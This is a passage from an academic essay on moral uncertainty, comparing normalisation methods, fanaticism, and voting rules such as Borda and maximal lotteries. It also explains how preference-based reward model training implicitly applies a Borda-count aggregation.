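Every theory then runs from 0 to 1, except that a theory on which all the options are equally good stays as it is, since its range is zero. MacAskill and colleagues give an example with three options and two theories, each with a credence of 50%:

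| Option | Theory 1 | Theory 2 | Average of raw scores | Average after range normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0.5 |
| B | 9 | 90 | 49.5 | 0.9 |
| C | 0 | 100 | 50 | 0.5 |

C narrowly wins on the raw scores, but only because Theory 2's numbers happen to be bigger. B, the option that is nearly the best on both theories, wins easily after normalisation.

Sepielli objects that equalising the range is arbitrary. We could just as well equalise the distance from the average option to the best one, or from the average to the worst, as the economist Amartya Sen had pointed out about comparisons between people. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues answer that some choices are better than others at giving theories "equal say", meaning equal influence for equal credence. They reject both alternatives because turning a theory's scores upside down shouldn't change its influence. Under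 either alternative it can, for example when a theory has a few terrible options and many good ones.

Range normalisation passes that test but fails another, because it can let a theory with very little credence decide what someone should do. Suppose someone has 1% credence in an absolute ban on lying and 99% in a form of utilitarianism on which the best outcome is ten billion happy lives and the worst is ten billion lives of agony. A murderer comes to the door looking for her family. If both theories have the same range over all possible options, then lying to him is as bad on the absolutist theory as forcing ten billion people into lives of agony is on the utilitarian one. She would have to tell him the truth, even if her credence in the ban were only 0.000001%.

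Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore prefer variance normalisation, which subtracts the theory's mean score and divides by its standard deviation σ:

$$t_{\text{var}}(a) = \frac{t(a) - \bar{t}}{\sigma_t}, \qquad \sigma_t^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(t(a_i) - \bar{t}\right)^2$$

Every theory then has the same average squared distance from its mean. Subtracting the mean is only for convenience, because it changes all of a theory's scores by the same amount.

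They have two arguments that equal variance means equal say. The first starts from a theory on which all options are equally good, which can't influence any decision. We can measure a theory's influence by how far it is from complete indifference. If there are *n* options, a theory's scores are the coordinates of a point in *n*-dimensional space, and indifference is any point whose coordinates all equal the same number *m*. The squared distance between them is the sum of (*t(a)* − *m*)², which is smallest when *m* is the theory's mean. The distance to the nearest point of indifference is therefore

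$$d = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(t(a_i) - \bar{t}\right)^2} = \sqrt{n}\,\sigma_t$$

Since *n* is the same for every theory, equal distances require equal standard deviations, and so equal variances. For example, a theory that scores two options −4 and 1 is about 3.5 from indifference, while one that scores them 3 and 4 is only about 0.7 away. To give the two theories equal influence, we would have to multiply the second theory's scores by five.

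This argument assumes that straight-line distance is the right measure. If we instead measure distance by the largest difference on any single option, the same reasoning leads to range normalisation. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that straight-line distance isn't obviously correct, though they think its geometry is the most natural.

Their other argument uses voting power, the chance that an extra vote changes the result of an election. Suppose we know nothing about the other theories in play, and we add a tiny credence *p* to theory *t*. This shifts the comparison between options *a* and *b* by about *p* × (*t(a)* − *t(b)*), which changes the decision only if the existing lead was smaller than this shift. If the possible leads are spread smoothly around zero, the chance of a change is proportional to the gap between *t(a)* and *t(b)*. When the decision changes, the improvement,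 as *t* values it, equals that gap. The expected improvement is therefore proportional to the gap squared, which averages twice the variance over all pairs of options. So adding the same small credence gives every theory the same expected improvement only if their variances are equal.

This seems the better argument because it measures influence by its effect on decisions, but it depends on counting both how often a theory changes the outcome and how much the theory gains. If we counted only how often it changes the outcome, we would have to equalise the average gap instead of the average squared gap.

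Variance normalisation reduces the power of the absolute ban on lying, but perhaps not by enough. If a theory puts half of all options at the top of its range and half at the bottom, its standard deviation is half its range. If another theory has 1% of options at each extreme and the rest in the middle, its standard deviation is about 7% of its range. Equalising the standard deviations makes the second theory's range about seven times as wide as the first's. A factor of seven is far too small to permit a lie that saves one family when the scale extends to ten billion lives. For the lie to be permitted, the extremes would have to be extremely rare among all possible options, and it is unclear how anyone could tell whether they are.

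Sepielli argues that theories need not have equal influence, because fairness is owed to people rather than theories, and that if little is at stake according to a theory, we should represent it that way. MacAskill and colleagues accept this for comparable theories. They recommend variance normalisation only for theories that aren't comparable, where there are no true stakes for it to distort.

### The options that set the scale

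Both kinds of normalisation depend on which options we include. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt illustrate this with Abdullah, who runs a grant programme and is considering four proposals. One would give cash to poor communities, one would distribute leaflets promoting veganism, and one would try to eradicate a local disease that mostly affects humans but also harms some animals. The fourth would look for a migraine treatment by injecting rats with huge numbers of randomly chosen chemicals. Abdullah is unsure whether all sentient creatures count morally or only humans do. The last two columns of the table use range normalisation and assume equal credences.

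| Proposal | All species count | Only humans count | Average without the rat study | Average with the rat study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers | 10 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.93 |
| Vegan leaflets | 20 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Disease eradication | 15 | 9 | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| Rat study | −50 | 0 | – | 0.00 |

Adding the rat study to the options changes what Abdullah should fund from disease eradication to cash transfers, even though the study is so bad on both theories that nobody would choose it. Its score of −50 widens the range of the all-species theory from 10 points to 70, which shrinks that theory's differences between the other three proposals to a seventh of their former size. Because the range of the humans-only theory stays at 10, the effect is the same as cutting Abdullah's credence in the all-species theory from 50% to 12.5%. Adding the rat study also reverses the choice under variance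 normalisation.

The set of options therefore implicitly weights the theories, and someone could manipulate it. An applicant who wanted the cash transfers to win would have a reason to submit the rat study. The same problem can arise when a developer scores draft answers for privacy and for information, then normalises each set of scores across the drafts. Adding a draft that publishes a patient's entire medical record would make the normalised privacy differences between the sensible drafts very small.

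Greaves and Cotton-Barratt reply that we can calculate the range or variance using only options that aren't dominated. An option is dominated if another is at least as good on every theory and better on at least one. The leaflets dominate the rat study, so it would no longer affect the scale.

This solves the problem in the example, but not in a slightly different one. If the rat study helped humans a little more than the cash transfers, and so scored 10.1 on the humans-only theory, no option would dominate it any longer. It would still be a terrible choice, and including it would again make cash transfers win, by about 0.92 to 0.91.

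A more thorough solution is to normalise each theory once, over all the options that anyone might face, instead of separately for each decision. One more grant proposal would then make almost no difference. Normalising within each decision has other drawbacks. Because it gives every theory the same range or variance in every decision, it can't represent a white lie mattering little on utilitarianism and a lot on Kant's theory. With only two options, it favours the one backed by more total credence, so it can favour B over A, C over B and A over C, just as My Favourite Option did for Ursula.

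Normalising over all possible options is difficult because nobody knows where a given option stands among them. We'd also have to decide how much of the space of possibilities each option takes up. If we just counted options, we could change a theory's variance by describing one option as two, such as flicking a switch to the left and flicking it to the right. MacAskill and colleagues avoid this by giving each option a size, known as a measure, and dividing it when they divide the option. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, it is doubtful that there is any principled way to choose the sizes, and the choice affects the results. If the rat study had a size of only 1% and the other three proposals shared the rest equally, the study would still nearly halve the differences between those three on the all-species theory under variance normalisation.

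Philosophers who favour normalising theories by variance disagree about which options to include. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord prefer to normalise over all possible options. In a book published the same year, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord tentatively prefer to normalise within each decision, partly because people can do this in practice. Bargaining methods need no exchange rate between theories, but choosing a starting point for them is similarly difficult.

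### When a tiny credence decides everything

If theories do share a scale, MEC faces the problem of fanaticism, where a theory with very low credence dominates a decision because its stakes are enormous. Szabo and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier version of their firefighting robot. The robot can see through an open door on the right that someone has collapsed and will die unless it controls the flames. There is a 50% chance that four people are at home behind a closed door on the left. The robot can deal with only one room before the firefighters arrive.

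On utilitarianism, the robot should go left, where it can expect to save two people instead of one. On a duty-based theory, it must help the person it knows to be in immediate danger. The robot has a credence of 0.99 in utilitarianism and 0.01 in the duty-based theory:

| Option | Utilitarianism (0.99) | Duty-based theory (0.01) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left room | −1 | −10,000 | −100.99 |
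| Right room | −2 | −1,000 | −11.98 |

Under MEC, the robot goes right, because utilitarianism contributes a difference of 0.99 between the rooms and the duty-based theory contributes 90. The robot would go right at any credence in the duty-based theory above about 1 in 9,000.

The result here depends entirely on the −10,000, which Szabo and colleagues chose to represent the force of an obligation. They assume that all the scores are already on a common scale. If Gracely is right, we could divide the duty-based theory's scores by 10,000 without changing the theory, and the robot would go left. So the example is a problem only for people who believe there is a real exchange rate between theories. Some of them may still find the example realistic, since international law forbids torture even to prevent a catastrophe, and that ban is hard to represent with modest numbers.

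Szabo and colleagues define fanaticism formally. They call a method *k*-fanatical if, whatever theories and options we start with, we can add theories with a combined credence of at most *k* that determine the ranking. The final ranking is then the one the added theories would produce alone, and differs from the one the original theories would produce alone. A method is "Pascalian", after Pascal's wager on the existence of God, if it is *k*-fanatical for every *k* between 0 and 0.5, however small.

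They prove that MEC is Pascalian. Suppose the averages from the original theories all lie between −*s* and *s*, so no two options differ by more than 2*s*. We then add a theory with credence *k* on which each option is (2*s* + 1)/*k* points better than the one before it. Weighting by credence cancels the division by *k*, so the new theory contributes a lead of at least 2*s* + 1 between any two options, which the original theories can't reverse. If the credence is one in a million, the gaps only have to be a million times as large.

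### Trimmed means, medians and the worst case

Szabo and colleagues compare MEC with three other methods. Maximin ranks each option by the lowest score any theory gives it. The trimmed mean sorts the theories by how they score an option, drops theories from each end until dropping another would remove more than a share *k* of the credence, and averages the remaining scores. The weighted median uses the middle score, with at most half the credence in theories that score the option lower and at most half in theories that score it higher.

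| Method | Robot's choice | How little credence can dominate |
|---|---|---|
| MEC | Right | Any amount |
| Maximin | Right | Any amount |
| Trimmed mean, *k* = 0.1 | Left | Anything above 0.1 |
| Weighted median | Left | Not fanatical for any *k* below 0.5 |

Maximin ignores credences, so any theory with low enough scores can determine the choice, however little credence it has. Very high scores don't have this effect. If the duty-based theory scored the rooms 1,000 and 2,000 instead, the rooms' lowest scores would be the utilitarian −1 and −2, and the robot would go left.

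With the trimmed mean, an extreme theory comes to dominate suddenly rather than gradually as its credence rises. When *k* = 0.1, the duty-based theory has no influence at a credence of 0.10. At 0.11 it is no longer trimmed, the left and right rooms score −1,100.89 and −111.78, and the robot goes right. It is strange that a rise of one percentage point is enough for a theory with no influence to start deciding the choice.

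Another defect is more surprising. Because the method trims each option separately, it can prefer an option that is worse on every theory. Take three theories and *k* = 0.25:

| Theory | Credence | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory 1 | 20% | −100 | −48 |
| Theory 2 | 50% | −50 | −49 |
| Theory 3 | 30% | −1 | 0 |
| Trimmed mean | | −31.6 | −34.1 |

Theory 1 gives option A its lowest score and has little enough credence to drop. Theory 2 gives option B its lowest score but has too much credence to drop, so all three theories count for B. A comes out ahead although B scores higher on all three theories. This violates the weak Pareto principle, as Szabo and Modgil's adjusted credences did. An easy repair is to remove exactly a quarter of the credence from each end, even if that means dropping only part of a theory. B then comes out ahead, with a score of −43.7 against −45.1 for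 A.

The weighted median always respects that principle, but if one theory has more than half the credence, its score is the median, so the other theories never matter, whatever the stakes. The median then has the same fault as My Favourite Theory. Szabo and colleagues concede that this may be a serious drawback of avoiding fanaticism this way, and suggest moderate trimming as a compromise.

The result about the median also promises less than it seems to. To show that a method is not fanatical, it is enough to find one starting point from which newcomers with little credence can't take over. Szabo and colleagues start with a single theory, which keeps a majority whatever they add. Without a majority theory, the median can give the decision to almost anyone:

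| Theory | Credence | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory 1 | 49% | 100 | −100 |
| Theory 2 | 49% | −1 | 3 |
| Theory 3 | 2% | 1 | 2 |
| Weighted median | | 1 | 2 |

Theory 3 provides the median for both options, so B wins by one point, despite a 49% credence that it would be a disaster. If we removed Theory 3, A would win by 49.5 to −48.5. Theory 3 therefore determines the outcome, although it has only 2% credence and its stakes aren't high. Szabo and colleagues would let a minor theory break a tie between its rivals, but the rivals here aren't evenly balanced.

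MEC only requires theories to share a unit. Maximin, the trimmed mean and the median also require them to share a zero, because they sort scores from different theories. Adding 1,000 to both of Theory 3's scores leaves the difference between the options on that theory unchanged, so MEC gives the same answer, but the median now favours A. Anyone who doubts that theories share a unit has even more reason to doubt that they share a zero.

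Normalisation can also prevent fanaticism. If we normalise within the robot's decision, the robot goes left because 0.99 is more than 0.01. Baker argues that this makes MEC insensitive to the stakes, when sensitivity to them was the main reason to prefer it to My Favourite Theory. The objection clearly holds when we normalise within a two-option decision. If we normalise over all possible options, a theory can still have more at stake in one decision than in another, but it can't have higher stakes than its rivals in general.

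### Whether some fanaticism is right

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that fanaticism is always a mistake. For example, a woman who is almost certain that only consequences matter might still refuse to kill one person to bring about a somewhat greater good, because she gives a little credence to theories on which killing is gravely wrong. Her refusal seems sensible, but under the median she should kill.

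Their example on the other side is Heiyau, who is almost sure that insects feel nothing. She has read that about 10<sup>19</sup> insects are alive at any time, more than a billion for every human being. Even with a one-in-a-million chance that insects can suffer, the expected number of suffering insects would be over a thousand per person, so she devotes nearly all her time and money to helping them. Many people would think she had gone wrong, but it is hard to say where.

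There is a serious argument for following the arithmetic, at least when the uncertainty is about facts. Suppose we can either give a benefit to one person chosen at random from a million, or take a one-in-a-million chance of giving a slightly larger benefit to all of them. Each person is equally likely to benefit either way, but would receive more under the gamble. If we should choose the option that gives everyone better prospects, we should gamble, even though we will almost certainly help nobody. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that this argument supports only a weak form of fanaticism, and that stronger forms need further premises.

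The usual ways of avoiding fanaticism have problems too. We could ignore very small probabilities, but many small risks can add up to a large one. Or we could put an upper limit on how much value there can be. Then, for some large enough number of lives, we should prefer a chance of saving that many to a 1% smaller chance of saving any greater number, even a trillion times as many. But people who accept fanaticism can face a gamble that they must value more than any of its possible results. They will then sometimes make a series of choices that is certain to leave them worse off than an alternative, or pay to avoid learning something.

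MacAskill and colleagues expect that whatever solves the problem for factual uncertainty will also solve it for moral uncertainty. Baker gives a good reason to doubt this. Even if a person can put a limit on her own values, she can't put one on every theory that might be true. On some forms of utilitarianism, each additional happy life adds as much value as the last, so total value has no limit. As long as she has any credence in such a theory, MEC has to include it without a limit. Infinite stakes are worse, because if she gives some credence to a theory on which an act is infinitely good and some to another on which it is infinitely bad, the act's expected choiceworthiness is undefined and MEC can't evaluate it.

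The argument in favour of fanaticism doesn't transfer easily either. In the gamble with a million people, everyone agrees on what counts as a benefit, and each person has better prospects if we take the gamble. Heiyau's doubt is similar because it is about whether insects can feel pain. Someone certain that they feel pain but unsure whether it matters morally couldn't appeal to anyone's improved prospects without first assuming that insects' prospects count.

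## Voting between theories and the voting rule inside preference training

Normalising, trimming and averaging all need numbers, but some moral theories only rank options. MacAskill and colleagues think Kant's ethics is probably one of these theories. It ranks murder as worse than lying, and lying as worse than failing to help someone in need, but they doubt that it makes sense to ask which gap is bigger. In 2016 MacAskill proposed treating such theories as voters, with each theory's ranking as a ballot weighted by our credence in the theory. Developers hold a similar vote, usually without meaning to, when they fit a reward model to the judgements of people who disagree.

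### Theories as voters

MacAskill and colleagues introduce the idea with Julia, a judge who is very confident that a man on trial for murder is innocent. If she acquits him, the crowd outside will riot and several people will die. If she convicts him, the crowd will go home. She can also call for a retrial, which would end in an acquittal later, when a riot is much less likely.

| Theory | Julia's credence | Ranking, from best to worst |
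|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 35% | Convict, retrial, acquit |
| Common-sense morality | 34% | Retrial, acquit, convict |
| Duty-based theory | 31% | Acquit, retrial, convict |

Under My Favourite Theory, Julia should convict the defendant, because she has the most credence in utilitarianism. My Favourite Option gives the same answer. But a retrial seems the better choice, because she is certain that it is at least the second-best option and almost as confident that it is the best as she is that conviction is.

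Two ideas from voting theory support the retrial. A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every rival head to head, and the retrial beats conviction by 65% to 35% and acquittal by 69% to 31%. The Borda count instead gives each option a score on each theory, and adds up the scores weighted by credence:

$$B(a) = \sum_t c(t)\,\big[\text{options } t \text{ ranks below } a \;-\; \text{options } t \text{ ranks above } a\big]$$

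If no theory ranks two options equally, counting only the options below *a* produces the same order. The score for *a* is then the sum of its shares of the credence in each head-to-head contest. The retrial scores 0.65 + 0.69 = 1.34, acquittal 0.96 and conviction 0.70.

The Condorcet method and the Borda count can pick different winners when one option wins narrowly and another wins by a lot. MacAskill and colleagues compare this to a tennis tournament in which one player wins every match on a tiebreak, while another loses narrowly to her and easily beats everyone else. The first player is the Condorcet winner, but the second has won more points and would win on the Borda count.

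### Why MacAskill chose Borda

Voting theorists often prefer methods that elect the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. Such methods need a fallback for when there is none. Jason, a sales manager, has three applicants for a job. He has 30% credence in a theory that ranks them A, B, C, 30% in one that ranks them B, C, A, and 40% in one that ranks them C, A, B. A beats B by 70 to 30, B beats C by 60 to 40, and C beats A by 70 to 30, so no applicant beats both of the others. A common fallback, the Simpson–Kramer method, chooses the option whose worst defeat is the smallest. Here that is C, who is also the Borda winner.

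The main argument against Condorcet methods is that they can violate a condition that MacAskill and colleagues call Updating Consistency, which says that raising one's credence in a theory should never make the outcome worse according to that theory. An example involves Jane, a commander who has to take aid through enemy territory. She can bomb a hospital as a distraction (A), bomb an ammunition factory (B), go through a moderately armed area (C) or go through a heavily armed area (D).

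| Theory | Credence before | Credence after | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 5/16 | 5/20 | A, B, C, D |
| Consequentialism that ignores enemy soldiers | 3/16 | 3/20 | D, A, B, C |
| Mild non-consequentialism | 3/16 | 3/20 | D, A, C, B |
| Moderate non-consequentialism | 4/16 | 4/20 | B, C, D, A |
| Thoroughgoing non-consequentialism | 1/16 | 5/20 | C, D, B, A |

At first, the Simpson–Kramer method selects D because D's worst defeat is smaller than any other option's. Jane then hears good arguments for thoroughgoing non-consequentialism, and her credence in it rises to a quarter. The method now selects B, even though that theory ranks B below D. Under Borda, the same change in credence moves the choice from A, which the theory ranks last, to D, which it ranks second.

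The economist Hervé Moulin proved that every Condorcet method has this fault in some cases. Among the familiar and plausible voting systems, the only ones that avoid it are scoring rules, which award points for each place in a ranking and add them up.

MacAskill and colleagues single out Borda among the scoring rules by adding a condition called Cancellation, which requires all the options to tie if, in every pair, each option is equally likely to be the better one. Someone with 50% credence in the ranking A, B, C and 50% in C, B, A should then be indifferent between all three. It would be reasonable to prefer B as the safe choice, but they reply that this is a kind of risk aversion, which they shouldn't build into voting because they don't build it into MEC.

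### Distances that the theories don't supply

That reply treats a step up from second place as exactly offsetting a step down to third. On an ordinal theory, there is no fact about whether it does. Tarsney (2017) raises this as a general objection in *Rationality and Moral Risk*, arguing that the Borda count is arbitrary unless there are numerical values behind the rankings, so it doesn't respect theories that have none. On Kant's ranking, the Borda count makes the gap between murder and lying equal to the gap between lying and failing to help, which is the kind of comparison that MacAskill and colleagues say Kant's theory can't support.

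They could answer that Borda only counts head-to-head contests and implies nothing about the distances between options. They say explicitly that the scores are a device for deciding and do not represent choiceworthiness. But then it is unclear why a decision between A and B should depend on how each performs against C. C's place between A and B would be a reason if it showed that A and B are far apart, but that argument relies on distances again.

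Some theories don't rank options but only sort them into permitted and forbidden. Tarsney's later paper *Vive la Différence?* gives the example of an extreme libertarian view that forbids violating certain rights and regards everything else as equally acceptable. Under Borda, the gap between a permitted and a forbidden option on such a theory equals the total number of options, whereas neighbouring options in a full ranking are always 2 points apart. The libertarian's single distinction therefore counts as much as moving five places in a full ranking when there are ten options, but only two places when there are four, and nothing in libertarianism explains this difference.

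Most people will also have some credence in theories with numbers and some in theories without. One approach is to combine the numerical theories first and let the result vote against the others. Take a case with three theories:

| Theory | Credence | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Theory 1 | 4/9 | Ranks A, B, C, without numbers |
| Theory 2 | 2/9 | A = 20, B = 10, C = 0 |
| Theory 3 | 3/9 | A = 0, B = 10, C = 20 |

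Theories 2 and 3 share a scale, and their combined score is highest for C. Together they have 5/9 of the credence, so they outvote Theory 1 and C wins. If the person loses all her credence in Theory 2, Theory 1 has 4/7 of the credence and A wins. She then chooses A because she stopped believing a theory that favours A, which violates Updating Consistency.

MacAskill and colleagues therefore tentatively combine all the theories in one step, giving the Borda scores of ranking-only theories the same variance as the scores of numerical ones. Tarsney objects that this effectively ignores the difference between the two kinds of theory. In *Vive la Différence?* he compares three responses: adding structure to theories that lack it, discarding structure from theories that have it, and combining theories in stages. He tentatively defends the last as the least bad. That approach fails Jane's kind of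 test, so accepting it means giving up the main argument for Borda in mixed cases, which are surely the usual ones.

He also doubts that one rule can suit everybody. The Borda count uses only rankings and credences, so it leaves out how the theories treat risk and what kinds of reasons they include. Suppose someone is torn between two duty-based theories that both forbid running more than a 50% risk of violating an absolute constraint. She already has a rule for uncertainty that both theories share, and it's hard to see why she should use Borda instead.

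### The options on the ballot

Borda has another problem, even when every theory has a complete ranking, because splitting one option into two can change which option wins. Suppose Sophie can let a runaway train kill five people (A), flick a switch so that it kills one person instead (B), or push a large man onto the track to stop it (C). She has 40% credence in utilitarianism, which ranks the options B, C, A, 30% in a simple form of Kantianism that ranks A first and the others equal, and 30% in a more sophisticated form that ranks them A, B, C. Flicking the switch beats doing nothing by 0.5 to 0.4. But if Sophie learns that she can flick the switch to the left or to the right, and counts these as two options, doing nothing wins by 0.6 to 0.5.

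MacAskill and colleagues solve this with the same option sizes that they use for variance normalisation, but the result then depends on those sizes. With Sophie's credences, flicking the switch wins only if pushing the man takes up more than two-sevenths of the space of options. Nobody knows how much it takes up, and the amount seems irrelevant to whether she should flick the switch.

Sizes also don't help when an option disappears. If applicant A withdraws, Jason should switch from C to B, because 60% of his credence favours B over C. MacAskill and colleagues think it would be reasonable to find this unacceptable, but on balance they accept it. In elections, this dependence encourages people to misstate their preferences. A voter in place of the theory that ranks the applicants A, B, C could pretend to prefer B to A, and B would then win instead of C. MacAskill and colleagues point out that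 this isn't a danger with theories, because they can't misstate their preferences.

Gustafsson's argument against My Favourite Theory also applies to Borda. But the argument requires theories with expected values, and MacAskill and colleagues don't recommend Borda when all the theories have them. Borda's dependence on the list of options is harder to avoid. Developers face this problem too, and their voters are real people, who can lie about their preferences.

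### The election inside a reward model

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that the usual way of fitting a reward model ranks answers by Borda count. The result concerns hidden context, their term for anything that affects people's judgements but isn't available to the reward model. Judges may differ in their values, or one judge may apply different criteria on different days. In their example, a company trains an assistant to help school students apply to college. Most of its customers are rich and prefer not to read about grants for poor students. The reward model has no record of anyone's income, so the assistant learns to leave the grants out.

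Let *p(a, b)* be the share of judgements that prefer answer *a* to answer *b*, with *p(a, a)* set to one half. The Borda count of *a* is its average share against all the answers in a set of *n*:

$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{b} p(a,b)$$

The theorem states that the fitted reward of one answer is higher than that of another exactly when its Borda count is higher.

The reason lies in what the best fit requires. Training makes the observed choices as probable as possible under the Bradley–Terry model, and at that point each answer's predicted wins add up to its actual wins:

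$$\sum_{b} \sigma(r_a - r_b) = \sum_{b} p(a,b)$$

The left side is the same function of each answer's reward, and it rises as the reward rises, so an answer with more actual wins must have a higher reward. The model's predictions for individual contests can all be wrong as long as the totals are correct. Developers may add a small penalty on large rewards so that a best fit always exists, and this leaves the order unchanged.

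Siththaranjan and colleagues assume unlimited data and a reward model flexible enough to give any answer any reward. They also assume that developers draw pairs of answers uniformly at random, so that every answer is compared with every other equally often. Real datasets don't meet these conditions. Many contain just one pair for each request, so the reward model has to generalise from similar requests. The theorem therefore describes the target of standard training rather than its exact result.

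The context also has to be hidden from the reward model. In HH-RLHF, people judged some comparisons for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues found that reward models could usually infer the criterion from the request, because the requests in the two parts were so different. To study the effect, they had to hide the criterion by having GPT-3.5 relabel half the data according to the opposite one.

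If hidden context only adds the same kind of random noise to every answer, the fitted rewards provably still rank the answers by their average value. A conflict between values can distort that ranking because it raises the value of particular answers for some judges and lowers it for others.

### A majority favourite that loses

In the earlier example, a woman asks a hospital's assistant for her brother's diagnosis. The assistant could tell her (A), decline but offer to ask her brother for permission (B), or simply refuse (C). Suppose 60% of judgements are based on the value of information, which gives the ranking A, B, C, and 40% are based on the brother's rights, which gives B, C, A. The dataset doesn't record which value a judge applied.

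| Contest | Judgements that follow information (60%) | Judgements that follow rights (40%) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | A | B | A wins, 60 to 40 |
| A against C | A | C | A wins, 60 to 40 |
| B against C | B | B | B wins, 100 to 0 |

A is the Condorcet winner, but B has the highest Borda count and therefore the highest reward. Adding each answer's shares against its two rivals gives A 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, B 0.4 + 1.0 = 1.4, and C 0.4 + 0 = 0.4.

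Solving the equations above puts B's reward about 0.3 above A's and 1.5 above C's. The fitted model predicts that people choose A over B 42% of the time, but they do so 60% of the time. Giving each option a single reward cannot reproduce all three results, and the best fit ranks A and B in the wrong order.

If C is removed, A beats B by 60 to 40 and gets the higher reward, even though nobody wanted C or changed their mind about A or B.

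*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) uses a case with the same structure. Three out of five people like blue best, but red gets the highest Borda count. The paper treats this as a clear failure, which it probably is for colours. In the hospital case, though, B seems at least as good an outcome as A, since everyone ranks it first or second and it respects the brother's privacy. B resembles the retrial that Julia should call for.

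Whether B is really better depends on how much the judges care, which comparisons can't show. If the people who follow information value the answers A, B and C at 10, 9 and 0, and those who follow rights value them at 0, 10 and 9, B averages 9.4 and A averages 6. If the values are instead 10, 1 and 0 for information and 0, 2 and 1 for rights, B averages 1.4 and A still averages 6. Both sets of values produce exactly the same comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that when the context is hidden, no method can always recover the order of the answers' average values, even with unlimited comparisons. The reward model picked B because of how B did against a bare refusal, so if B is the better answer, the model picked it by luck.

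### Choosing which answers to compare

Developers usually sample the answers for comparison from a language model, so some kinds of answer appear more often than others. The theorem's proof extends easily to this case. If developers draw both answers in a pair independently from the same source, the fitted reward ranks each answer by the average share of preferences it wins against answers from that source, and common answers count for more in that average.

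In the hospital case, let *q* be the proportion of sampled answers that are bare refusals. B gains 0.4 on A from each contest with C, while A gains 0.1 on B from each contest with A or B. A therefore gets the highest reward if

$$0.1(1-q) > 0.4q, \quad\text{that is, if } q < 0.2$$

The reward model favours telling the sister when bare refusals make up less than a fifth of the sample, and asking her brother when they make up more. The proportion *q* plays the same role as the size of an option in Sophie's case, except that here someone sets it.

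The source of the answers can also change during a project. An early version of a model might refuse bluntly a third of the time and a later one only a tenth of the time. If developers collect new comparisons from the later version, the answer with the highest reward changes from B to A, even though the judges, their values and the request are the same. Counting the examples that concern privacy wouldn't reveal this. Developers weight the judges' values when they choose which answers to show them, so developers who want to know what their data favour need to record how they chose the answers.

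Judges can also exploit the dependence on C. In the case with equal sampling, people who want the sister to get the diagnosis could falsely say they prefer a bare refusal to asking the brother. If a little over a third of them did so, B's score would fall below 1.2 and A would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators have an incentive to misreport for this reason. Most paid annotators probably don't know or care enough to try, but an organised group rating a public chatbot might. MacAskill and colleagues could dismiss tactical voting as an objection to Borda because theories can't lie, but a company that learns from people can't use that defence.

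### Changing the rule

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, February 2026), a review, describes training objectives in general as implicit rules for combining preferences, which developers often adopt without asking whether the rule is a good one. Some alternatives need no new kind of data. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that Borda is the only scoring rule that developers can compute from the shares *p(a, b)* alone, but developers can also use those shares to compute several rules based on head-to-head majorities.

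Siththaranjan and colleagues tried a different change, training reward models on their relabelled version of HH-RLHF to predict a spread of possible rewards for each answer. They then compared answers by a value near the bottom of the spread, with only 1% of the predicted rewards below it. They tested the models on jailbreaks, which are requests designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. A standard reward model preferred the harmful answer in 25.1% of cases, while the cautious models did so in 20.3% and 13.4%, depending on how they represented the spread. On ordinary requests, the cautious models picked the more helpful answer about 66% of the time, compared with 68.2% for the standard model.

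That is a minor drawback in a safety filter. As a rule for settling moral disagreement, though, the method comes close to maximin, because an answer that a minority strongly dislikes will score badly however many people want it. The spread doesn't show whether the minority has a serious objection or was careless.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues propose maximal lotteries, an idea that dates from the 1960s. A lottery here is a set of probabilities for giving each answer. Write *M(a, b)* for the margin by which people prefer *a* to *b*, which is *p(a, b) − p(b, a)*. A lottery π is maximal if no other lottery π′ beats it on average:

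$$\sum_{a,b} \pi(a)\,M(a,b)\,\pi'(b) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every lottery } \pi'$$

The maximal lottery is the solution to a game in which two players each pick an answer and the winner collects the margin. If there is a Condorcet winner, the maximal lottery always chooses it. In the hospital case, the assistant would always tell the sister as long as the margin estimates were accurate, whether or not C was on the list and however often C appeared in the sample. Listing the same answer twice also makes no difference, which solves Sophie's problem with the switch.

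When the majorities run in a circle, the lottery divides the probability among the options. Jason would hire A with 20% probability, and B and C with 40% each. C is less likely than A or B to lose badly, but B beats C, so a player who always picked C would lose to one who picked B. Maura-Rivero and colleagues point out that standard training handles such circles poorly. If three answers form a symmetric circle, their Borda counts are equal, and random variation in training will give one of them a slightly higher reward. The language model may then give that answer nearly every time.

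The lottery also does better than the Simpson–Kramer method in Jane's case. Before she changes her mind, it gives A a probability of 1/7, and B and D 3/7 each. Afterwards it gives B 4/7, D 2/7 and C 1/7. Jane has become more confident in thoroughgoing non-consequentialism, which ranks the options C, D, B, A from best to worst. On that theory, her chance of choosing the best option rises from zero to 1/7, her chance of choosing one of the best two stays at 3/7, and her chance of choosing the worst falls from 1/7 to zero. The example that counted against Condorcet methods therefore doesn't count against the lottery, though one case doesn't prove that lotteries always satisfy a version of Updating Consistency.

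Developers can make a language model behave like a maximal lottery by using Nash learning from human feedback, which Rémi Munos and others introduced in 2023. Instead of giving each answer its own reward, they fit a model that compares two answers and predicts how many people would prefer each. They then train the language model to produce answers that do as well as possible, according to the preference model, against those of the strongest competing model. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that the exact solution is a maximal lottery. In controlled experiments, their approach followed majorities and handled circular preferences and irrelevant options better than standard RLHF did.

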